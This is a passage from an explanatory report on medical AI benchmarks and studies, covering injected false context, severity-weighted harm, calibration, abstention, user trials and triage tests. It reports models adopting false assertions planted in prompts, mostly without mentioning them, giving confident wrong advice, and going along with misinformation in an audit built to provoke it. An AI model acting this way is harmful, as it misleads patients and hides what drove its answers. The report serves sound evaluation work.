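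Zhou and colleagues also gave the models a sentence for every option, a true one for the correct answer and a false one for each of the others. Average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as on the original items, and GPT-5.4 improved to 85.0%. The improvement is partly artificial because the true sentence gives the answer away, but the strong models could usually tell a true claim from a false one when they saw both. A chatbot that reads several sources may therefore be safer than one that reads a single inaccurate page.

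A panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers reviewed 89 responses from the three stronger models in the table. In 34 of them (38.2%), the model gave a wrong answer, relied on the false claim and could have caused serious harm. At least 75 of the 89 responses were wrong, a much higher share than these models produced on the benchmark as a whole, so the sample mostly shows how harmful the failures are, not how often a false sentence leads to dangerous advice.

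### Is the altered question still fair?

In all these studies, a fall in accuracy on changed items doesn't prove that the model had merely memorised the originals, because the changed items may be harder or stranger, and people might do worse on them too. Accuracy fell by 12 points on GERB even though nobody had published its problems in the form the models saw, so contamination can't be the whole explanation for such falls. If anything, a model that had memorised "propylthiouracil" should be harder to distract, because it wouldn't need to read the rest of the question.

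Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added openings such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" to 150 MedQA items and found that six mostly small models changed their answer in 20.3% of comparisons. This could point to bias, since a patient's race and sex shouldn't affect most of these answers, but some changes may be reactions to a garbled question or ordinary variation between runs. A program added the openings automatically, and one came directly before a question about the statistics of a published study. The researchers acknowledge that an opening about a 45-year-old can also precede a case about a newborn.

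An expert panel checked 89 sampled MedMisBench items and found the added sentence clinically plausible in 80.9% and the original answer still correct in 84.3%. Suppose the models switched answers on all of the other 15.7%, the faulty items, and every switch was justified. By a rough calculation, that would account for 15.7 points of the 51.5-point fall. The models would still have lost 35.8/84.3, or about 42%, of their correct answers on the sound items. The sample is small, but faulty items can't plausibly explain most of the fall.

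A more difficult objection is that exam candidates learn to treat everything in the question as true. If a vignette states that guidelines advise against a drug, a model that accepts this may be following exam convention rather than showing poor judgement. Zhou and colleagues tested this indirectly by warning three models that the added context might be false, outdated or irrelevant. Without the warning, the models lost between 35% and 64% of their correct answers. The warning reduced that loss by 10 to 14 percentage points. The convention may therefore explain some of the lost answers, but the models still accepted many false claims after the warning.

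Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, designed a better control. They presented 8,627 of the MedMisBench items in five versions. One had no addition, two added medical evidence for one of the options (invented in one version, true in the other), and two added only an assertion that an option was correct (false in one version, true in the other). A bare assertion contains no medical information, so it can't make the medicine harder or change which treatment is best.

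The models followed the false assertion more often than the invented evidence. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option in 21% of cases after false evidence and in 49% after a false assertion. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 43% and 62%, and for a small version of DeepSeek's R1 they were 63% and 73%. Added difficulty therefore can't be the main reason models go wrong. These models could answer many of the items correctly without the assertion, although it might look like a leaked answer key, which could be some reason to follow it.

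On a subset of 1,153 items, GPT-5.4's visible response didn't mention the assertion in 87% of cases, compared with 52% for false evidence. When the response didn't mention the assertion, GPT-5.4 had chosen the asserted option 61% of the time. A user who receives such an answer can't tell that a stray line in a pasted document decided it.

The exact size of these effects depends on the set-up. Zhou and colleagues' results for GPT-5.4 on the same question sets imply that false evidence led it to the wrong option in at least 28% of cases, not 21%. A different prompt or model version could explain the difference.

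An expert baseline would settle more of the dispute, but neither Akimitsu nor Zhou and colleagues report how economists or doctors do on the altered items. The reviewers of MedMisBench saw the answer key while judging the questions, so their reviews don't provide that baseline. If doctors under exam conditions also lost a quarter of their correct answers to a false guideline, we would think differently about a model that lost half.

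### Do newer models fall less?

Newer models generally start from a higher score, so they often still do better on the altered questions. But across the 38 models in GERB, Akimitsu found no correlation between accuracy on the clean problems and the number of points lost. Among the strongest models, the loss ranged from 2 to 23 points. Qwen3.7 Max, the most accurate model overall, was among the least affected, but buyers can't infer resistance to distraction from a high score.

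Guo and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse as models improve. They measure the gap between a model's accuracy on the ordinary items and how often it chooses "None of the above" when it should, and this gap grows with model size. But the gap can also grow when a larger model does better on both tasks, if it improves more on the ordinary items. A tiny model that guesses on both has almost no gap. On the journal cases, GPT-5.2 correctly chose "None of the above" more often than the older GPT-4o. Guo and colleagues write that GPT-5.2 did so least often of all the models, which doesn't match their own figures for those cases.

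Raising the reasoning setting had mixed effects in MedMisBench. The share of correct answers lost fell from 39.6% to 36.1% for GPT-5.4 and from 42.6% to 39.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but rose from 61.7% to 65.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 37.5% to 54.0% for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro only two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5.4, so the large difference between those two models has little to do with age. The way each developer trains its models to treat the text in a prompt seems a more likely cause, although none of these studies tested that.

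Letting a model look things up may help more than waiting for a newer one. On the hardest part of MedMisBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 81.5% of its correct answers without web search and 16.1% when it could search and check its sources. Flash-Lite still lost 40.7% with the same tools. This part of the benchmark has only 93 items, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's percentages are each based on the roughly 30 it originally answered correctly. Its improvement is too large to be chance, but the exact size is uncertain. Zhou and colleagues didn't repeat the search test on the easier questions that make up most of the benchmark.

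## What does average accuracy hide about confidence and the worst answers?

A model with 96% accuracy gives 400 wrong answers in every 10,000. The harm depends on which questions it gets wrong. Each error lowers the score by the same amount, whether the model overstates how long a cold lasts or tells someone with crushing chest pain to wait until Monday.

### Weighting errors by severity

The table compares two invented models with the same accuracy. A mild error counts as 1 unit of harm, a moderate error as 8 and a severe error as 24.

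| Errors in 10,000 answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 360 | 240 |
| Moderate | 36 | 100 |
| Severe | 4 | 60 |
| Total | 400 | 400 |
| Weighted harm | 744 | 2,480 |

Model B does more than three times as much harm. With weights of 1, 2 and 4, it would do only 1.5 times as much (680 against 448), so the size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of weights.

The weights in the table come from NOHARM, a benchmark by a team based mainly at Stanford and Harvard (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, *First, do NOHARM*). The team chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, from 16,399 written consultations in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist about a patient. They changed details to protect the patients' privacy and listed 4,249 tests, drugs, referrals and other actions that a model might recommend. Three physicians independently rated each action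 from 1 to 9. A 9 means that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that taking it could. Ratings of 8 and 2 stand for moderate harm, 7 and 3 for mild harm, and 4 to 6 for uncertain benefit. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians agreed that it was.

The model writes its plan in its own words, and grader models match the plan to the list. If a patient on blood thinners reports black stools, which suggest internal bleeding, recommending ibuprofen would be an error of commission, and leaving out a blood count would be an error of omission. A plan with any severe error scores zero for that case.

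In a 2026 update, the worst system made at least one severe error in 24.6% of cases and the best in 2.9%. A control that always reassured the patient made at least one in 37%. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) notes that omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A multiple-choice exam can hardly detect omissions, because the right action is always among the options. But NOHARM's figure for omissions may be too high, since the grader can count an action as missing when the plan implied it without stating it.

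These percentages describe potential harm on selected cases, and a doctor reading the plan might catch the error. Wu and colleagues chose the weights to keep the ranking of models stable and did not measure how much worse a severe error is for patients. Removing the rule that a severe error scores zero barely changes the ranking.

### Do ordinary benchmarks predict safety?

The first version of NOHARM compared 31 models' severity-weighted safety scores with their results on other evaluations. Safety scores had a correlation of 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.64 with LMArena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes. Even the higher correlation leaves 59% of the variation in safety scores unexplained. Wu and colleagues found no significant correlation between safety and MedQA accuracy, although with 31 models they could have missed a modest one.

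In the update, scores on general benchmarks correlate with NOHARM scores across the whole range of models, but among the top half they barely predict the rate of severe errors. This is partly expected, because correlations shrink when models have similar scores, and a model with a 3% rate fails on only about three of the 100 cases. The benchmark also contains ten variants of each case, for 1,100 tasks, but a model that fails one variant tends to fail the others. After a standard correction for this clustering, the tasks provide about as much information as 115 to 185 separate cases. A buyer can reasonably use general benchmarks to rule out weak models, but they offer little help in choosing the safest of the leading ones.

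The first version also included an expert baseline of ten internal medicine physicians, who worked on 30 of the cases with internet access but no AI. The best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the physicians on safety, and the weakest models scored 19.2 points lower.

### Missed dangers and false alarms in current models

Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026) provides severity-weighted scores for the newest models. Twenty models each read summaries of 900 synthetic patients and decided whether to flag a dangerous condition. A model loses 7 points for missing a danger and 1 point for raising a false alarm or flagging the wrong danger. A perfect model scores 100, and flagging the same condition for every patient scores 0. The "simple average" column, calculated for this report, gives misses and false alarms equal weight.

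| Model | Dangers missed | False alarms among benign cases | Simple average | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% | 14.8% | 73.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.2% | 27.3% | 14.8% | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.0% | 40.4% | 21.2% | 60.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 10.2% | 23.5% | 16.9% | 40.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0% | 16.9% | 16.0% | 19.9 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 has almost the same simple average as Claude Opus 5.5, but it misses about eight times as many dangerous conditions. GPT-5.2 has the worst simple average in the table but still comfortably beats two other models, because most of its errors are false alarms. The difference between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra could be due to chance.

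False alarms carry a small penalty in this scoring system, but they are common. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients at a clinic have a dangerous condition. At Claude Opus 5.5's error rates, the model would miss about one of them and raise about 263 false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many urgent tests the clinic can do.

Cortico, which sells clinical software, took the patients from a public set of artificial cases. It checked its labels against a reference written by AI reviewers, some of which were also among the ranked models. It also set aside cases when the summary wasn't enough to determine the correct handling. In an audit, models gave unsafe answers to 27.0% of the cases set aside, compared with 14.8% of those kept, so the scores probably understate how often models fail on complicated patients.

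### Asking the same question again

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so two people who send the same question can get different advice. If a model gets a question wrong on 5% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one wrong answer in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Average accuracy doesn't show whether a model's errors are spread across all questions or concentrated in a few. One model might err on 5% of attempts at every question, while another always fails the same 5% of questions and never fails the rest. Both have 95% accuracy, but if each question is asked ten times, the first model gets all ten attempts right on about 60% of questions and the second on 95%. Asking again can expose the first model's errors but not the second's, because the second repeats its mistakes every time.

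For open-ended replies, HealthBench has a measure called worst-of-k. The model answers each item several times, the lowest of k scores counts, and the benchmark averages these minimums over all items. The result can only fall as k grows, though each doubling usually costs less than the one before. Suppose the replies to an item average 60 points and vary around that with a standard deviation of 10, following a normal distribution. The expected minimum is then:

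| Replies (k) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lowest score | 60 | 54 | 50 | 46 | 42 |

The 2025 survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench drops by a third, which would take o3 from its average of 60 to about 40. These results are from early 2025, and current models may be steadier. Some of the drop must also come from the grader model, because if it sometimes marks a good reply too harshly, the minimum score will fall even when the replies are equally good.

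The worst-answer score also depends on whether answers are drawn with or without replacement. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) collects ten answers to each of 60 cases and draws k of them without replacement, so at k = 10 the worst answer always counts. *CARM* (2026), a paper on training methods, draws from 16 answers with replacement. At k = 16, a question with 15 correct answers out of 16 then scores (15/16)¹⁶, or 36%, whereas drawing without replacement would give zero.

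*CARM* also warns that worst-of-k measures repeatability, not robustness to changed conditions. To measure robustness, NOHARM uses the variants of each case and reports the score on the worst one. Scores fall as the number of variants grows, and they fall proportionally more for weaker models.

### Calibration and the decision to call a doctor

Wrong answers do less harm if the model signals that it might be wrong. There are two common measures of how well stated confidence matches results. Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by confidence, for example 80% to 90%, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there:

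ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. The Brier score compares each answer's confidence p with the outcome y, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better on both. Suppose three hypothetical models each answer 1,000 questions with 90% accuracy, in a clinic where a doctor reviews every answer whose confidence is below 80%.

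| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 99% on 800 answers, 54% on 200 | 99% on all | 90% on all |
| ECE | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.058 | 0.098 | 0.090 |
| Answers the doctor reviews | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answers nobody reviews | 8 | 100 | 100 |

Model A is unsure about most of the questions it gets wrong, so the doctor reviews 92 of its 100 errors but also has to review 108 correct answers. Model B sounds certain about everything. Model C has a calibration error of zero because it claims 90% confidence on every answer and is right 90% of the time, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. The Brier score distinguishes A from C because it also reflects how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

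The confidence level below which a doctor should review an answer depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a review imposes a burden c, a wrong answer does harm h, and the confidence in the answer is p, review is worthwhile when (1 − p) × h is greater than c, or equivalently when p is below 1 − c/h. If the burden of a review equals the harm of one mild error, then under the NOHARM weights the doctor should check answers below 87.5% confidence where a mistake would do moderate harm, and below about 96% where it would do severe harm.

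### Confident errors on MedQA

An October 2026 experiment shows how much the usefulness of the same stated probability can vary. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 "decision models" on the 1,273 US test questions in MedQA. A decision model chooses from a fixed list of options and returns a probability for each. The most accurate, a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, got 89.08% right. The most accurate ordinary language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, got 96.86%.

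When the 13 models gave an answer at least 90% probability, their error rates ranged from 1.71% for TypeSafe's JEV to 12.77% for Solar Decide Flash. JEV and a third model, Solar Decide, gave these answers almost the same average probability (98.2% and 97.9%), but JEV was right 98.3% of the time and Solar Decide 89.2%. Although some of the errors may be faults in the answer key, JEV matched the key on nearly all of its 877 confident answers, so faulty keys are unlikely to explain why Solar Decide did so much worse.

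If the clinic applied its rule to JEV with a threshold of 90%, a doctor would review 396 of the 1,273 answers, including 134 of the model's 149 errors. The other 15 errors would go unchecked. That is a useful result for a model with only 88.3% accuracy. With Solar Decide, the same threshold would let through about 110 errors.

Freyer and colleagues also ran each decision model three times. GPT-6 Luna's decision version gave the same answers every time, including 137 wrong ones, so asking again would have caught none of them. JEV usually repeated its answer too, but its probability for that answer stayed the same across all three runs on only 45% of questions. Most changes were small, but an answer at 89% in one run and 91% in the next would go to the doctor the first time and straight to the patient the second.

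Freyer and colleagues collected no probabilities from the ordinary language models, so the experiment doesn't measure the confidence of the chatbots most people use. On the questions put to the economists' panel, chatbots' stated confidence poorly predicted whether they matched the experts, but this may not hold in medicine.

### When the right response is not to answer

A model can also respond to doubt by declining to answer, which researchers call abstention. Ordinary accuracy scoring discourages this because "I don't know" scores nothing, while a blind guess among four options scores a quarter of a point on average. Exam designers can change the incentive by subtracting w points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above w/(1 + w). With a penalty of 1 point, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and with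 a penalty of 9 points, only when it is more than 90% sure.

MetaMedQA tests whether models recognise questions they can't answer. Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, added confidence scores to medical exam questions and included some with no correct option and some that nobody could answer from the information given. They evaluated 12 models on three abilities:

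- whether higher confidence went with higher accuracy
- how often the model noticed that the correct option was missing
- how often it recognised that a question was unanswerable

All 12 models had significant deficiencies despite high accuracy on the ordinary questions, and they gave confident answers even when no option was correct. These models are now old, but the weakness hasn't disappeared. When the right option was missing from journal cases in the CLEAR study, GPT-5.2 detected this only about half the time.

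Griot and colleagues treat these abilities as parts of metacognition, or knowledge of one's own knowledge. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), a reanalysis with GPT-5.5 and the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano, argues that a model may have one of these abilities without another. A model could have well-calibrated confidence on ordinary questions and still pick a wrong option when the right one is missing. This seems plausible, because noticing a missing option means rejecting every choice, while ordinary calibration only requires a sense of which questions are hard. If so, a good Brier score on MedQA wouldn't show that a model abstains when it should.

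Abstaining can also cause harm. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would recognise every unanswerable question in MetaMedQA but give no useful advice. In NOHARM, where omissions cause most of the severe harm, a plan that leaves out an urgent test scores the same whether the omission came from uncertainty or oversight. A model can abstain usefully by telling someone with crushing chest pain that the cause is uncertain but that they should still call an ambulance.

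## Do people who consult a high-scoring model reach better decisions?

A score for a model's reply measures only the reply. Whether someone with a sudden, severe headache goes to hospital also depends on what they tell the model and what they do with its answer. To account for these factors, researchers have to give a model to ordinary people and score the people's decisions.

### A trial with 1,298 people

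Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this question in a randomised trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), and revised each one until they all agreed on the right level of care from five options: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions each patient might have, and the researchers pooled their lists.

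In autumn 2024, 1,298 British adults worked through one or two scenarios each, as though they were the patient. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants named the healthcare service they needed and the medical conditions that led them to choose it. The service was correct if it matched the doctors' choice, and the conditions were correct if at least one was on the doctors' list. Each group gave 600 responses.

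The researchers also gave the scenarios and questions directly to the models. The table shows how the models performed alone and how often they mentioned a relevant condition when a participant consulted them.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
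| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while participants who used them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high as those of the participants who used the models, which puts its success rate at 48% at most. The trial doesn't show why the control group did better. It may be that health websites have a page for each condition, which makes the names easy to notice.

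The fall from 95% to 34% concerns naming the illness. When choosing where to seek care, the models alone were right only 56.3% of the time, so a participant who always followed their advice would still often have chosen wrongly. Participants with a model chose correctly in fewer than 44.2% of cases, not significantly different from the control group. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. These models therefore didn't improve decisions, and they left people with a poorer idea of what might be wrong.

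### Where the correct answers were lost

Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, 26 percentage points less than when the models read the whole scenario. This was partly because users left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts, and in 16 of them the user's first message contained only some of the information needed. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

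The models also made mistakes of their own. Two participants described the brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model gave a British user part of an American phone number and then the Australian emergency number. In two cases, the reply focused on a single term that had little to do with the problem, such as "Saudi Arabia".

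The larger loss came after the model had mentioned the right condition. A relevant condition came up in conversation about twice as often as participants named one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, little better than picking at random from the model's suggestions. A list of possible causes leaves the user to choose between them, which is the hard part of a diagnosis. One participant went along with the model because it "seemed pretty confident".

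Some people used the models well. A few steered the conversation back after a mistake, and one held back a symptom to check whether the model's suggestions would fit it.

### Whether cheaper tests would have predicted the result

Trials like this are slow and expensive, so a benchmark that could replace them would be useful. Bean and colleagues compared the participants' results with the models' accuracy on 236 MedQA questions that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly. Across scenarios, the two sets of scores were barely correlated.

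The difference in level is convincing, but the lack of correlation is less so, because only six of the MedQA questions were about tinnitus and ten about brain haemorrhage. With six questions, one lucky guess raises the score by 17 percentage points, and noise of that size can hide a real relationship.

They also tried simulated patients, a method many developers use because it needs no volunteers. GPT-4o, instructed to use lay language and show no medical knowledge, played the patient and consulted each of the three models. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, both well above the rates for real participants. Their choices also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one, while real people given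 the same scenario disagreed with each other.

Simulation was little better at predicting which scenarios people would find difficult. When simulated patients using GPT-4o scored 10 points higher at choosing care on one scenario than on another, real participants scored only about 3 points higher. Simulated and real scores for naming conditions were unrelated. A developer who relied on these simulations would have overestimated how well people do and looked for problems in the wrong scenarios.

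### What a correlation of 0.59 permits

The trial included only three models, too few to show whether people do better with a higher-scoring one. Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, collected 702 clinical evaluations of 85 models from 168 published studies, though without users. They compared how the models ranked in each study with how they ranked on common benchmarks. MedQA was the best predictor of the clinical rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.59, where 1 means two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

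Kim and Yoon also report Kendall's tau, which is easier to relate to a decision. Ignoring ties, tau is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. MedQA's tau was 0.52, so 76% of pairs were in the same order and 24% were in opposite orders. A hospital choosing between two of these models by MedQA score alone would pick the better one about three times in four, compared with half the time if it tossed a coin.

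How much the score helps depends on the task:

| Task | Rank correlation with MedQA | Pairs of models in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 0.80 | 87% |
| Clinical knowledge | 0.70 | 82% |
| Diagnosis | 0.70 | 81% |
| Answering patients | 0.52 | 72% |
| Overall management | 0.48 | 73% |
| Extracting information from notes | 0.28 | 60% |

The last column is calculated from tau. Some of these figures are based on very little data, since the row for answering patients covers seven tasks and the row for treatment covers five. Each task compared 3.6 models on average, and with three models a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1.

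A correlation between rankings is no evidence of how good any of the models are, since the rankings could match perfectly even if every model gave dangerous advice. The three-in-four figure also comes from models ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o. It wouldn't hold for two of today's leading models, because their MedQA scores are too close to separate them.

The 0.59 correlation probably overstates how well MedQA predicts clinical performance, because much of what Kim and Yoon call real-world clinical performance looks like another exam. Two-thirds of the evaluations were multiple choice. MedQA's correlation was 0.76 with tests based on board exams and 0.54 with those based on clinical vignettes. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had a correlation of 0.54 with clinical performance, almost as high as MedQA's. This suggests that MedQA predicts clinical results mainly because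 it reflects a model's general ability, which almost any decent benchmark would also measure. Kim and Yoon also had to estimate about 42% of the medical benchmark scores statistically, because nobody had published them.

### An audit designed to provoke mistakes

In April 2026, several news outlets reported that chatbots answer medical questions badly half the time, based on an audit in *BMJ Open* by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues. According to HealthDay (2026), the researchers asked five chatbots ten questions on each of five topics (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance). Experts rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic.

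The headlines left out how the researchers chose the questions. According to Patient Safety Learning (2026), they picked topics prone to misinformation and designed the prompts to push the models towards false claims or harmful recommendations. As with the red-teaming cases in HealthBench Professional, the resulting failure rate is a poor guide to how models handle an ordinary question about a sore throat. It still matters to ordinary users, because someone who has read that a diet cures cancer may well ask which diet works best, and a model that goes along with the premise could strengthen the belief.

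The chatbots were also old. The test took place in February 2025, but PsyPost reports that it used ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from November 2022. Each chatbot answered only 50 questions, so comparisons between them mean little. ScienceAlert reports that 58% of Grok's answers were problematic and 50% of Meta AI's, a difference of four answers. A more lasting concern is that the chatbots declined only two of the 250 questions, even though the questions invited bad advice.

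### How urgent is it? Testing ChatGPT Health

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Within weeks, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, an independent test of its advice on how soon and where a patient needs care. According to *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, an article from the American Academy of Family Physicians, clinicians wrote 60 cases and the researchers presented each in 16 versions, for 960 responses in all. ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies and too much in 65% of non-urgent cases.

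Ramaswamy told Digital Health that ChatGPT Health handled textbook emergencies such as strokes well but struggled when the danger was less obvious. OpenAI had said at launch that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). That disclaimer only partly addresses the problem, because someone who asks whether a symptom can wait until Monday is still asking for triage.

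Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave a better reply in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. In the released data, they found that the 52% figure comes from only four of the 60 cases. Two describe an asthma attack and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. In each pair, one case includes test results and the other only symptoms. Each case had 16 versions, giving 64 responses, and 33 of these were not urgent enough. Of those 33, 28 were about asthma, so the claim about "half of emergencies" mostly reflects one illness.

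The original prompt also told the model to choose one of four letters, from A for staying at home to D for going to the emergency department now, and not to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same 60 cases to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer separately:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy on all 60 cases | Emergencies given too little urgency |
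|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Overall accuracy hardly changes with the format, but the emergency figure triples. Every free-text answer marked as missing an emergency advised the patient to see a doctor the same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, a typical reply told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. Grader models had to turn such replies into a single letter and often chose C, which means care within 24 to 48 hours. A doctor on the research team thought C was appropriate for the replies of this kind they reviewed.

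So the 52% is a poor estimate of how often chatbots fail in emergencies, but that doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test the product, which wasn't available in Australia, and one doctor's view of a few replies is weak evidence. Their defence of the free-text answers also relies on the user, because about 60% of these answers made the advice depend on something the patient had to check or report. Participants in Bean's trial often failed to pass on information or act on it, and a plan with two conditions is easier to misunderstand than an instruction to go now.

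*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) compares newer chatbots on questions about breathing problems. Among 50 high-risk responses from each chatbot, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. The 8% for ChatGPT-5.5 is four responses, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. The researchers wrote the questions and judged the replies, so this test, like the one of ChatGPT Health, had no patients who might leave out information.

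### Would newer models help people more?

The models Bean and colleagues tested are two years old, which weakens their findings less for naming conditions than for choosing the level of care. When given the full scenario, the models already named conditions successfully 95% of the time, so more medical knowledge could add at most five points. To help users more with this task, newer models would have to be better at getting information out of people and giving them an answer they can use. Choosing the level of care left much more room for improvement, since the models alone were right only 56% of the time. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks, but they don't think this settles whether users will do better.

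There is good evidence that the first of those skills can improve. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, recruited 13,917 people through the Fitbit app. They had symptoms of their own, which also meets the objection that a written scenario is no substitute for being ill. The study randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of a chatbot based on Gemini. One version answered health questions and let the user lead. The other four interviewed the user before reaching a conclusion, either with the standard questions doctors learn (when did it start, where is it, how bad is it) or with questions the model chose itself.

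Each version listed up to five possible diagnoses, and the list counted as correct if it included the healthcare provider's diagnosis. The four interviewing versions were 27.57% more accurate on average than the one that let the user lead. The standard questions led to a correct list in 77.5% of cases and the model's own questions in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The gain over the user-led version came from instructions alone, with no change in the model's medical knowledge, and an exam benchmark would not have measured it.

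The chatbot also beat doctors who read the same conversations: its odds of including the right diagnosis were about 2.6 times theirs. But the doctors were at a disadvantage because they couldn't ask their own questions or examine anyone. When they felt confident in their diagnosis, they did about as well as the chatbot, and its advantage came from conversations where they were unsure. Only 1,228 of the participants reported a diagnosis that the answers could be checked against, and they may have remembered it wrongly.

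Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not what people did after reading it. In Bean's trial, the larger loss of accuracy came after people read the chatbot's answers. A list of five diagnoses could increase that loss because it gives users more wrong answers to choose from.

A second 2026 trial, which measured what people concluded, found a large benefit, but its participants were medical students. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* randomly assigned 68 students to diagnose cases with or without a language model. Those with a model got the top diagnosis right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. On a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model were correct, compared with none of those without one.

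The cases may explain part of the difference from Bean's trial. The students identified their diseases only about a third of the time without a model, while the British public was given common conditions such as gallstones and hay fever, which are easier to find with a search engine. But the students also knew which findings to report to the model and could recognise a good suggestion. Most people who ask a chatbot about their health can do neither with much confidence. If this medical knowledge helps explain the difference, a model with a high exam score is most useful to people who already know some medicine.

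People with real symptoms might do better or worse than volunteers working from written scenarios. Someone in pain can describe it better than a volunteer paid £2.25 can summarise a paragraph about it, and has more reason to take care. But fear might make them worse at judging the model's reply. Bean and colleagues used scenarios to avoid putting anyone at risk, and they suggest moving to more realistic conditions only once models succeed in this kind of test.

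### Decisions about money

None of these trials asked anyone to make a financial decision, so they are only indirect evidence about financial decisions. *AI Financial Advice* scores ChatGPT's recommendations against economic theory, which amounts to testing the model alone. The Pearl.com survey about losses blamed on chatbots has no comparison group, so it can't show whether chatbot users lose more money than other people. Neither shows whether someone who consults a high-scoring model manages their money better than someone who asks a relative or reads a government website.

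Financial advice could easily go wrong in the same ways. Suppose a woman asks whether to put $200 a month into savings or her pension. Her employer would match her pension contributions, but she doesn't mention this because she doesn't know it matters. A model that doesn't ask may give a balanced answer that leads her to miss $200 a month in matching contributions. Even a model that does ask may list four reasonable options with the advantages of each and leave her to choose.

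Researchers could test this much as Bean and colleagues did, by giving people household budgets for which financial planners agree on the best choice and randomly assigning some of them a chatbot. Agreement would be harder to get from the planners than it was from the doctors. A question about an employer's matching contribution has a fairly clear answer, but how much to keep in shares depends on how someone would feel about losing a third of that money.

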